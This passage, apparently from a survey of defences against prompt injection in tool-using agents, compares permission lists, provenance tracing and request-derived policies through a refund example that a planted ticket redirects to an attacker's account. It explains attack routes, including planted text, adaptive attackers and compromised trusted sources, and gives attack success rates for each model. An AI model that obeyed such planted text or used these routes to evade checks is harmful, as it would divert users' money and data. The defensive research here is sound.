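Mellafe Zuvic also used the model GLM-5.2 as an adaptive attacker, giving it the reason for each refusal and letting it try again for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine malformed calls and two harmless ones that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test of ten legitimate calls, ScopeGate refused none. With so few calls, though, a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The payout demonstration had only one approved account, the merchant's own. These results are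 better evidence that the code works than that a busy shop can maintain good lists.

A sweep of 27 models measured how often such a check would be needed, using planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 1.000 for GPT-4o mini. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the unauthorized action or produced a planted marker string. The sandbox prevented any real effect, so these are rates of attempts, not breaches. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that even some flagship models made the attempt.

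### Agenra's permissions and proofs

ScopeGate's lists are fixed before the conversation starts, which is awkward if the agent has to look up the right recipient. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can handle this case. Its main example is an agent that must send the public part of a report once to Alice, whose address it doesn't yet know. The policy contains a placeholder, called a slot, and specifies that only a particular field in the directory lookup's result can fill it. If the lookup later returns a conflicting address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task.

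A permission in Agenra consists of an action $\alpha$, a set of resources $R$, a set of allowed argument names $K$, a condition $\chi$ on the argument values, and a quota. It covers a call with action $\alpha'$, resource $r$ and arguments $x$ when

$$\alpha' = \alpha \;\wedge\; r \in R \;\wedge\; \mathrm{keys}(x) \subseteq K \;\wedge\; \chi(x)$$

and some of the quota remains. The condition on names is stricter than ScopeGate's rule, which checks only the arguments that the policy mentions. Every call needs a matching permission on two separate lists, one for the user and one that sets a ceiling for the application. Agenra charges the quota before the tool runs and doesn't refund it if the tool fails.

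For Dana's refund, the user's side of the policy would look roughly like this:

```text
resolve payee: GetOrder(order_id: 5521) -> account

user: [ refund.pay(@payee) {
          args: [order_id, account, amount, note]
          quota: 1
          where: { order_id: in(5521), amount: range(0, 200) } } ]
```

After the agent looks up order 5521, the slot holds AC-310. The policy then permits one refund to that account and none to AC-999. The shop doesn't need a general list of accounts.

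Agenra's decision-making code is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about its programs. The proofs show that both lists cover every admitted action, that no permission exceeds its quota, and that every address in a slot came from the designated lookup. They assume the software handles one call at a time.

The proofs rely on developers to describe each tool's effects correctly, choose trustworthy lookups and prevent the agent from bypassing the check. In one test, a batch tool performed more deletions than its description declared, and the monitor let an undeclared deletion through. If an attacker compromises the directory, Agenra will permit a message to the wrong address. The proofs also don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, or the Lean compiler and runtime.

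The application must also turn the user's request into a policy. If Dana clicks a refund button on the page for order 5521, ordinary code can fill in the order number. If she types her request into a chat, the application has to interpret it, and using a model for that would break Mellafe Zuvic's rule.

In trials with live agents, Agenra did no better than a simple hand-written check. Without a guard, a Qwen model made unauthorized sends in 15 of 20 attacked trials and a Hermes model in one of 20. Agenra and the hand-written check each reduced both counts to zero. In the GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show any benefit.

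### New recipients and outdated lists

Agenra's slots help when a trusted record contains the value, but sometimes none does. For example, Dana may be writing for the first time to a supplier whose address appears only in the supplier's own email. A strict list blocks the message, and a list that accepts any address gives no protection. Aljumaily and colleagues say their approach doesn't help in some cases, including when a legitimate argument comes from untrusted data.

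The amount in the rent example poses the same problem. The correct amount, 1200, depends on an increase of 100 announced in the landlord's notice, so the bank cannot list it in advance. A ceiling of 2000 would allow the correct payment, but it would also allow a payment of 1999 if someone had tampered with the notice.

An operator can send unlisted values to a person for approval. LangChain's middleware can do this by pausing a tool call only when the account isn't on the list. But it checks the list again after the reviewer answers, so if a colleague has added the account in the meantime, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. LangChain tells developers to make sure the check gives the same result both times. Keeping the list fixed during the conversation would satisfy that requirement.

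But fixed lists also go out of date. If a customer reports a stolen account and the shop removes it, a conversation that began earlier can still send money to that account. The shop could shorten its conversations, or it could read the account from the live order record, which it must then protect from anything the agent writes.

Updating a policy can block legitimate actions or allow unintended ones. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete files A and B once each. The software first tries a permission to delete B once, then a permission to delete A once. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A first uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent can also delete A twice. Agenra includes a tool that tests whether an edit preserves existing workflows. On 51 edits written by the researchers, it certified all 21 that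 did and none of the 30 that didn't. It doesn't test whether the new policy is safe, and it certified an increase in the sending quota that allowed a second copy of the report to go out.

### An approved account on the wrong refund

A general list of customers' accounts has a more serious weakness, because the attacker may be a customer. Suppose the attacker's account, AC-522, is on file. A planted ticket that names AC-522 instead of AC-999 passes every ScopeGate check, since the tool, the account and the amount are all acceptable and the runtime supplies the key. The more customers the shop has, the more accounts can receive somebody else's refund.

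Aljumaily and colleagues tested increasingly specific permission checks. They counted how many of 33 working attack variants each check would admit, then measured how often the attacker achieved their goal with real models.

| Check | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks executed, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks executed, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
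| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the particular task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The last check also restricted where confidential data could go. Its rates were low partly because its permissions matched the definition of an authorized call that the researchers used for scoring. The simple and hardened checks performed about equally with real models, whose arguments weren't disguised like those in the 33 variants.

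The results also depend on how complete the policy is. In a simulation with a fully compromised model, the average severity of the worst action was 0.69 out of 10 under the task-specific check. It rose to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 5.32 when that chance was 60%.

The shop's ownership check on the order record is more specific than a general list, and it blocks AC-522 for order 5521. It still lets through a refund on the attacker's own order, because nothing in that call shows that the order number came from a ticket rather than from Dana. The `note` is a different problem because it may contain any text. In the real-model runs, the attacks that passed the strictest check all put false statements in a report the agent was allowed to write, and Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot stop these attacks.

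## Tracing each argument to its source

The third position is to track where each value came from and refuse any authority-bearing argument that a stranger supplied. This blocks the refund on the attacker's own order, because the order number came from a ticket.

The rule also handles other cases that a list gets wrong. It rejects AC-522, the attacker's own approved account, because a ticket supplied it. If Dana types a new supplier's address herself, the message goes out even though nobody had listed the address. The ticket can still contribute to the `note`. Rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't judge whether text looks malicious.

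Tracing each argument to its source is difficult because there is no rule for carrying labels through a model call. The systems that take this approach differ mainly in how they work around the missing rule.

### Keeping the ticket away from the planner

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), splits the model's job in two. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For Dana's refund, the plan might be:

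```python
order = get_order(5521)
tickets = read_tickets(5521)
note = query_ai_assistant(f"Give the reason for the refund: {tickets}", str)
issue_refund(order_id=5521, account=order.account,
             amount=order.amount, note=note)
```

The privileged model wrote the plan before anything read the planted ticket, so the ticket cannot add a call or change `account`. It can still put a false sentence into `note`.

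The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. This check matters when the plan itself takes an account from untrusted text. If Dana asked for a refund to whatever account the customer gives in the ticket, the quarantined model's answer would go into `account`, and the policy could deny the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) cautions that Python's dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to obtain strong guarantees about these flows.

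FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built, hides text more selectively. Before adding a tool result to the history, it compares the label of each field with the label of the history so far. If adding the field would make the history less trusted, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a variable name. Dana's planner would see AC-310 and 84.00 from the order record, and a placeholder instead of the ticket. The history therefore stays trusted, whereas in the basic labelled agent one ticket made everything untrusted. When the planner passes a variable to a tool, FIDES puts the stored value back with its original label:

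$$\texttt{issue\_refund}^{T}\big(5521^{T},\ \text{AC-310}^{T},\ 84.00^{T},\ \text{note}^{U}\big)$$

The label on the tool's name also applies to the decision to call the tool. A policy can require T on the tool's name and the account, and accept U on the note.

Both designs depend on untrusted text never reaching the planner, which is harder to ensure when agents hand work to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the original CaMeL lets one agent paste a tool's output into the instructions it writes for another. The second agent's planner would then read an account number from a ticket as part of its instructions. The extended version gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter prevents the instructions from depending on any tool's output.

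### Whole calls or single arguments

Fan and colleagues developed PACT, the most explicit version of this position. They criticise CaMeL and FIDES for judging each tool call only as a whole. In their view, neither system can express the rule that text from a web page may appear in the body of an email but must not determine its recipient.

The papers contradict this. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce a CaMeL password-change policy that tests only one argument, the new password. Costa and colleagues describe a policy for a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, the distinction Fan and colleagues say is missing. *SPA* (2026) also describes FIDES as checking the labels of both a call's arguments and its context, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes label policies for agents in the same way.

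The criticism is fairer when applied to some policies that researchers have run. In the AgentDojo experiments with FIDES, the policy for sending money checked only the label on the decision to make the call, not the labels on the arguments. Under that policy, a planner could use the quarantined model to extract an account from the ticket and pass it on unread, and the payment would go through. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for browser agents, has an integrity rule that fails if the context or any input contains untrusted information, so an untrusted note alone would fail it. CaMeL and FIDES can both check individual arguments, but only if an operator writes a policy that does so.

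### PACT's roles and trust levels

PACT lets the planner read everything and checks each argument just before the tool runs. Every tool has a contract that gives each argument one of six roles. A `target` determines where an action goes, such as a recipient, file path or account. A `command` is something to execute, a `credential` is a secret, and `content` is text to deliver. A `selector` picks out an object, and a `control` changes how the tool behaves. The contract also sets a minimum level of trust for the argument, on a scale of four:

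$$\text{TRUSTED} > \text{USER} > \text{TOOL\_OUTPUT} > \text{EXTERNAL}$$

The TRUSTED label covers constants from the framework, and USER covers what the user typed. By default, results from internal tools get TOOL_OUTPUT, while web pages, emails and retrieved files get EXTERNAL.

Each value $v$ carries a tag $\langle O, \tau, B \rangle$, where $O$ is the set of sources that contributed to it, $\tau$ is its trust level and $B$ is the set of obligations that nobody has yet met, such as a required confirmation. When the agent combines values $u$ and $w$ into a new value $z$, PACT works out each part of the new tag separately:

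$$O(z) = O(u) \cup O(w), \qquad \tau(z) = \min\{\tau(u), \tau(w)\}, \qquad B(z) = B(u) \cup B(w)$$

The result keeps every source and takes the lower trust level. Dana's note draws on her request and on the ticket, so its tag is

$$\big\langle \{\text{Dana}\} \cup \{\text{ticket}\},\ \min\{\text{USER}, \text{EXTERNAL}\},\ \emptyset \big\rangle = \big\langle \{\text{Dana}, \text{ticket}\},\ \text{EXTERNAL},\ \emptyset \big\rangle.$$

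Before the call runs, each argument $v_i$ has to pass three tests:

$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min}, \qquad O(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset, \qquad B(v_i) \cup R_i \subseteq \text{Discharged}$$

Its trust must reach the minimum, none of its sources may be in the forbidden set $F_i$, and someone must have met every obligation, including those in $R_i$ that the contract adds. PACT's default settings give these results for the refund:

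| Argument | Role | Minimum trust | Sources | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `note` | content | EXTERNAL | Dana, ticket | EXTERNAL | passes |
| `account`, AC-999 | target | USER | ticket | EXTERNAL | blocked |
| `account`, AC-310 | target | USER | order record | TOOL_OUTPUT | blocked |

PACT blocks the attack and lets the ticket contribute to the note, but it also blocks the correct account. Dana asked for "the account on file" and never typed AC-310, so the value reaches the call only as tool output, which is one level below the required USER level.

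When a value fails a test, PACT can endorse it with a certificate $d = (r, s, \rho, \tau^{\max})$, which names the failed test $r$, the trusted procedure $s$ that validates the value, the roles $\rho$ it covers, and the highest trust level $\tau^{\max}$ it can grant. The shop could write a procedure that confirms AC-310 is the account on file for order 5521. The certificate would then raise AC-310 to USER for the `target` role only. The value's tag would still record its original source, and nobody could reuse the certificate to pass the same string as a command. This works, but the protection comes from the procedure, which is the same ownership check on the order record.

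Alternatively, the shop could lower the minimum for `account` to TOOL_OUTPUT and put the ticket reader in the forbidden set. The forbidden set is needed because another tool might process the ticket's text and return it as TOOL_OUTPUT, which would meet the minimum. The new value would still list the ticket among its sources, so it would fail the second test.

### The separation theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that a "flat" monitor cannot match one that sets a separate minimum level of trust for each argument. A flat monitor either always lets a tool run or blocks it whenever any argument falls below a set level of trust. The proof uses two calls to a messaging tool. In the first, the user chose the recipient and a web page supplied the body. In the second, the page supplied both. The least trusted argument in both calls comes from the page, so a flat monitor must treat the calls alike.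 Blocking both stops legitimate work, and allowing both lets the page choose the recipient. A monitor with separate minimums allows the first call and blocks the second.

The proof is correct but fairly limited. It assumes that every label and role is right, and it doesn't apply to CaMeL or FIDES when their policies check individual arguments.

It also doesn't account for who decided to make the call. PACT's planner reads the ticket, so text in the ticket could lead it to cancel order 5521 instead of refunding it. The argument would still pass because Dana typed that order number. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT doesn't stop attacks on the choice of tool. CaMeL stops them because its planner never reads the ticket, and FIDES stops them if the policy requires a trusted decision. PACT is therefore more useful partly because it omits a protection that the other two provide.

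### PACT's results

When the researchers supplied the correct provenance labels (oracle provenance), PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks in a set of 17 scenarios. CaMeL blocked every attack but allowed only three of the legitimate calls, while FIDES allowed six and missed five attacks. However, Fan and colleagues rebuilt CaMeL and FIDES as monitors of whole calls, so the comparison adds little to the theorem. PACT also made no errors on 50 further scenarios and 30 attacks that the researchers generated after finalizing the contracts.

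The AgentDojo runs are more informative, because there PACT had to infer its own contracts and labels. Fan and colleagues measured utility as the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed and security as the share of 27 injection tasks that failed. On the three strongest of five models, CaMeL and PACT both reached 100% security:

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Security, no defence |
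|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

PACT's lead of 8 to 16 percentage points over CaMeL is a difference of 8 to 15 tasks. The security results are much less informative. Two of these models resisted 26 of the 27 injections with no defence, so PACT could improve on them by only one. Even a perfect score on 27 attacks is compatible with a true security rate as low as about 88%. For the two weaker models, the paper reports PACT's security as 96.3% in the text and 100% in the results table, also a difference of one injection.

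In a controlled test, removing roles from PACT cut utility from 100% to 40%, and discarding the record of a value's earlier sources cut security from 100% to 80%. On AgentDojo, requiring USER trust for every argument regardless of role kept security at 100% but cut utility from 18.6% to 14.4%, a loss of four tasks. The runtime check adds little delay, with 99% of checks taking less than 272 microseconds. Inferring the roles and origins it relies on is harder. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic pipeline inferred 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly.

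### Masking the history

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener picks out the parts of the history that the next call needs, and the system redacts the rest before the model writes the call. If the screener drops the planted ticket, the ticket cannot affect the refund, so its label doesn't apply to the refund call. A mistaken redaction may spoil the task, but it doesn't let tainted data through unlabelled.

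One version of the screener uses a second language model to identify which parts matter, and the other uses attention scores from a small open model. The attention scores are informative but noisy. When the agent ran on Claude, 44% of the data that a call depended on scored below 0.2, as did most of the irrelevant data.

Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of utility under attack. But the screener works on the next call as a whole, so if Dana's note needs the ticket, the ticket stays in the history and the refund inherits its label. RTBAS then prompts Dana to confirm the call, which reintroduces some of the problem that PACT's roles solve.

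### Comparing expected and actual sources

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which determines in advance where each argument should come from. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes out the expected calls and, for each critical argument, the tools whose results may supply it. In the paper's example, an agent has to book a flight and a hotel, and a poisoned hotel listing contains a flight code. The plan lists the flight search as the source of flight codes, so the checker looks for the code in the flight search's results and doesn't find it. For Dana, the plan would list the order lookup as the source of the account, and AC-999 isn't in the lookup's results.

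The checker searches the tools' original output, because an attacker could corrupt a model-written summary of it. But if the search finds nothing, a model makes the final decision, and its published prompt is surprisingly lenient. The model must approve the value unless it can quote an injected instruction from the expected source's output, and it must not count an untraceable value as evidence of an attack. Read literally, this would approve AC-999, because the order record contains no such instruction. The check evidently works better than that in practice, since removing the check with GPT-4o on AgentDojo raised the attack success rate (the share of attacks that succeeded despite the defence) from 1% to 18%.

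With every layer in place, AuthGraph cut that rate from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks, against 79% without a defence.

### Matching frozen arguments to earlier values

*PACE* introduces a system of the same name that freezes a proposed call so its arguments can't change during the check. It then compares each argument with a register of the values already in the session and their recorded origins. AC-999 matches a value from the ticket, so PACE links the refund to the ticket. If nothing matches, PACE creates a new entry without that link. Exact matching suits account numbers, and PACE also recognises some encodings of protected values, but it misses paraphrases and translations.

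A second check compares the call's effects with permissions that ordinary code derives from the user's request. In an experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B on AgentDojo cases, either check alone cut attack success from 37.4% to zero, but utility fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with tracing and to 64.6% with the permission check.

PACE's tracing doesn't distinguish roles as PACT's does. It can rarely remove a single argument from a call the model chose, so it usually blocks the whole call. The collapse is therefore better evidence against blocking every tainted call than against tracing arguments.

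PACE is also one of the few systems in this group tested on recent models. With both checks, it held the most successful type of attack on each of three such models to a success rate between 0% and 8.1% on AgentDojo. An attacker that adapted its text after each failure succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. PACE's full formal guarantee doesn't cover the version used in these tests, which can let a blocked call through when the permissions allow it.

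### When the trusted source is wrong

The main objection to tracing is that a trusted source can supply the wrong value. Suppose the attacker gets into a customer's account and changes the refund details to AC-999. The order lookup then returns AC-999 with a trusted label, and every check on its origin passes. An accurate source can also supply a value that is wrong for this call, for example when the agent looks up a different order from the one Dana named.

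Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a file in a certain folder. An attacker has changed her address in that file. The runs with and without the attack use the same tools in the same order, with arguments from the same kinds of source, so a check that uses only this information can't tell them apart.

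Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't an authorization failure, because the user chose to trust the file, and they left such cases out of their evaluation. Their definition is consistent, but it means the 1% attack success rate excludes some of the attacks hardest for this approach. The user trusted the file to identify Alice, and probably didn't mean to trust everyone who could edit it.

More precise labels would help. If they listed who could have written each value, the shop could record that customers can edit their own refund details. But someone has to assign those labels correctly. In the FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. With policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack they counted as a real injection, but they had labeled the fields using knowledge of the attacks that no operator has in advance.

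### The cost in completed tasks

Tracing also stops agents from finishing some legitimate work. Averaged over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, an undefended agent using OpenAI's o1 completed 84% of tasks. FIDES completed 78% with its policy checks off and 61% with them on, while the basic labelled agent completed only 44% with checks on. Many of the remaining failures are deliberate. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an injection attack relies on.

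A better model fixes only some of these failures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacker present, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan didn't accomplish the task. A stronger planner might fix those. In 17, both CaMeL and a second checker that inspects the plan before it runs found a policy violation. A stronger planner helps there only if it can find a plan the policy allows.

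Comparisons between studies need care, because each team ran CaMeL itself:

| Study and model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, study's own system | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% (PACT) | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 48% | 69% (AuthGraph) | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 79% | 53% | 76% (AuthGraph) | 0% |
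| *PACE*, GPT-5.6-luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% (PACE) | 36.1% |

With the same model and benchmark, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks in one study and 48% in another. That gap is slightly larger than PACT's lead over CaMeL on the same model. Differences between the undefended agents explain part of it, but the share of the undefended agent's utility that CaMeL kept also differed, at 52% in one study and 66% in the other. CaMeL's 36.1% attack success rate, again for the most successful type of attack, is surprising because its planner never reads tool output. It may reflect how the PACE team configured CaMeL's policies. On another benchmark, the team's FIDES runs with Qwen completed no tasks and had twice as many successful attacks as the undefended agent, which suggests a faulty setup.

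The studies do agree that CaMeL performs poorly on open-ended work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the next step often depends on what the agent finds, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with GPT-4o and at most 4% with the newer models in the PACE study. AuthGraph completed 51% with GPT-4o, partly because it can extend its plan after reading a result, using only tools from a list fixed beforehand. Hiding text also slows the agent down. Wang and colleagues measured 49 seconds per task for CaMeL, 10 for AuthGraph and 5 for an undefended agent.

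Some tasks need an untrusted value in an authority-bearing argument. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe and buy the special ingredients, so the agent has to use the web page to decide what to buy. Dana has the same problem with a supplier whose address appears only in the supplier's own email. Tracing correctly identifies the address as coming from a stranger, but it doesn't settle whether she should use it. RTBAS and SPIDES ask the user to approve such calls. Prudentia, an extension of FIDES described in *APPA* (2026), lets the agent choose between endorsing the untrusted data and asking a person, which leaves part of the decision to the model.

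## Comparing each argument with what the user asked for

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong for the call. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send the Q3 summary to "my manager". If the model copies an outside address from a web page, a provenance check blocks the email. But even without an attack, the model might pick legal-team@company.com from the company directory instead of manager@company.com. The check would accept that address because the directory is a trusted source, and the summary would go to the wrong people.

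Such a value is trusted-but-unauthorized, meaning it comes from a trusted source but the user did not ask for it in this call. It can come from an outdated directory or an old email thread with no attacker involved, or an insider can plant it in an internal document. Under the fourth position, a value is safe only if this user authorized it for this call, so trusted-but-unauthorized values are refused.

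The case for this position is that the other three checks are indirect. Dana's session shows that she may issue refunds, a list shows that an account may receive them, and a provenance label shows where the account number came from. All three checks can pass for a refund she never requested. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, add that whether a call is appropriate depends on the task. Sending money is appropriate when the user asked for a refund and theft when the user asked for an inbox summary, but a fixed rule has to permit both or neither. Comparing the call with the request also catches the model's own mistakes.

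Attacks can also lead an agent to use a value that is trusted but wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written company policies into checks on tool calls. Its banking policy allowed transfers only to known payees. In one test, planted text falsely stated that the account holder had approved the change. The attacker never achieved the intended goal, so the official attack success rate was 0%. However, the agent diverted a payment to a different known payee in 4.9% of trials, and in 11 of 140 trials with a second model.

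### Progent's rules for one request

A request-derived policy is a set of permitted calls that a model writes from the user's request before any tool runs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give a model the request and the list of tools. The model drops the tools that the task doesn't need and writes conditions on the arguments of the rest. If Dana had typed the account number herself, the rule for her refund might be:

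```text
allow issue_refund when { order_id == 5521 and account == "AC-310" }
```

Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the rules and blocks it unless a rule allows it. This check blocks calls that use AC-999 and also those that use AC-522, the attacker's own approved account. A developer can build the check into the agent, or a user can run it as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy works without changes to the agent, but it can't check calls to built-in tools that don't go through those servers.

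On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this first policy cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved the injected goal) from 39.9% to 2.5% while maintaining utility. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about permitted calls can stop them.

Dana, however, asked for "the account on file", so the first policy cannot contain AC-310. It has to allow any account or block the refund. Progent can revise the policy once the agent has learned more. A model first decides whether a call might justify an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy $P'$. A solver then checks whether the set of calls that $P'$ allows lies within the set that the current policy $P$ allows:

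$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An update that only narrows permissions takes effect automatically. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, so permissions cannot grow without it. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that a narrower policy is correct. If the first policy allows any account, a rule that allows only the attacker's account, AC-999, is narrower. A model misled by the ticket could therefore write that rule, and the solver would accept it. The rule grants no new permission, but only because the first policy already allowed too much.

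1.0% of attacks succeeded with updates on and every expansion approved automatically. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Planted text written to influence the updates raised the success rate only marginally.

### Rules for values the request leaves out

A policy can also describe where a missing value must come from. Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", which names neither the person nor the amount. A Sapien policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls, and its conditions can refer to the results of earlier calls. For Dana, it might be:

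```text
get_order(order_id=5521)@order
  . issue_refund(order_id=5521, account=PREDICATE(is_order_account))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@order` stores the result of the lookup. The condition `is_order_account` is a short function that compares the proposed account with the one in `order`. The model that writes all this sees only Dana's request and the tools' documentation. The order record arrives later, as data for a condition that is already fixed and that the ticket cannot change.

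To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy would allow any sequence of calls that carried out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they stopped about twice as many attacks as a list of allowed tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

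Some requests, such as "complete the items on my TODO list", leave the instructions to another document. For these, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy, which a model fills after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence what the agent may do, but only within the part of the task that the user left to the list.

### When the model writes the wrong rule

A policy writer that never sees strangers' text can still write an incorrect policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a typical error, in which a rule about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule about every nurse. When a model wrote each policy in a single attempt, it left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. For Dana, the same error would turn "the account on file" into "any account". The policies in the paper governed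 ordinary access control rather than agents' tool calls, so the 60% figure is only a rough guide to how often a policy derived from a user's request would fail.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a monitor can't enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises existing systems for relying on an unvalidated model call to translate text into a policy, and proposes that translators come with a bound on how far the policy can diverge from the original text.

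Mellafe Zuvic would reject all these designs because a model writes the policy. But this circularity objection is much weaker when the policy writer sees only the request, because the ticket can then influence the call but not the rule. The model could still write a wrong rule by mistake. Accepting that risk seems reasonable for a one-off request, because no operator could have written the specific rule in advance.

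### IntentFlow's contract and its two directories

IntentFlow, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, combines intent with provenance and checks each argument separately. It runs between the planner and the tools and leaves the planner unchanged. A model reads the request and fills in an intent contract, a record of the action and the expected recipient, file path, endpoint (the address of a service), participants, date or query. For the email to the manager, the contract would contain roughly this:

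```json
{ "action": "send_email", "recipient": "manager@company.com" }
```

The address comes from an alias directory, which maps phrases such as "my manager" to exact values. An endpoint registry does the same for service names and also follows redirects and detects look-alike domain names. Ameur and colleagues compiled both by hand, with 77 aliases in the directory and 46 in the registry.

A table then gives each argument a role:

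| Tool | Authority-bearing | Content, payload or selector |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | recipient, attachment | subject, body |
| `create_calendar_event` | participants | date, description |
| `write_file` | path | content |
| `run_query` | endpoint | query |

Developers have to declare these roles, because inferring them is much less reliable. An argument $a$ with value $v$ is safe under contract $I$ and provenance policy $P$ only if it passes two tests:

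$$\text{IntentAuthorizes}(v, a, I) \;\wedge\; \text{ProvenanceAllowed}(v, \text{role}(a), P)$$

The legal team's address passes the second test but fails the first, so IntentFlow blocks the email. The manager's address passes both. If the directory can't resolve a phrase and the request doesn't contain the value itself, the hardened version of IntentFlow blocks the call, while another version asks the user.

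The prototype is more lenient than this rule. Apart from endpoints, it treats any string in the request as authorized for any authority-bearing argument. If a user asks the agent to summarize one file and save the summary in another, the prototype also accepts the first file's path as the destination, so the agent could overwrite the original.

### IntentFlow's benchmark

Ameur and colleagues tested 200 attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the same task, and counted an attack as successful if the corrupted call ran. All four checks below let every harmless version through.

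| Check | Successful attacks, of 200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 101 | 50.5% |
| Intent only | 74 | 37.0% |
| IntentFlow without hardening | 48 | 24.0% |
| IntentFlow, hardened | 24 | 12.0% |

The 24 attacks that got past the hardened version all changed content or payload fields: eight email subjects, eight event descriptions and eight file contents. None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. The 12.0% therefore depends largely on how many content attacks the benchmark includes. Ameur and colleagues don't claim to stop harmful text sent to an authorized recipient, which would include a false statement in Dana's `note`.

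Although both tests must pass, the intent test stopped most of the blocked attacks. On its own, it stopped all 126 attacks on recipients, participants, paths and endpoints. Checks on database queries stopped another 34, and provenance accounted for at most 16. But the evaluation used intent contracts known to be correct, called oracle contracts, which favours the intent test. Provenance might matter more if a model extracted the contracts and sometimes got them wrong.

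A second test used 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material. All 50 succeeded when provenance was the only check. IntentFlow stopped all 50 and completed all 50 harmless tasks. A simplified check modelled on CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it rejected 16 of the harmless tasks because they used aliases and it required each value to appear word for word in the request. The real CaMeL does not require this, so the 16 rejections reflect literal matching more than CaMeL itself. Ameur and colleagues also simplified the other published defences, and they do not use the comparison to rank defences.

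The oracle labels are the main limitation. In the 200-attack test, IntentFlow was also given labels showing which documents contained injections, which a deployed system would have to detect itself. When Ameur and colleagues repeated the test with a model extracting the contracts, no decision changed. They conclude that the benchmark is not a demanding test of extraction, not that extraction is accurate.

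When the hand-built registry is incomplete, IntentFlow also blocks harmless requests. In a separate test of endpoints, it blocked all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Asking the user about unresolved cases raised the number allowed to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly. IntentFlow also stopped all 20 ordinary injections adapted from AgentDojo, but rejected five of 20 harmless tasks. A simplified Progent-style allowlist stopped 19 and rejected none, so IntentFlow's added complexity is useful mainly when the wrong value comes from a trusted source.

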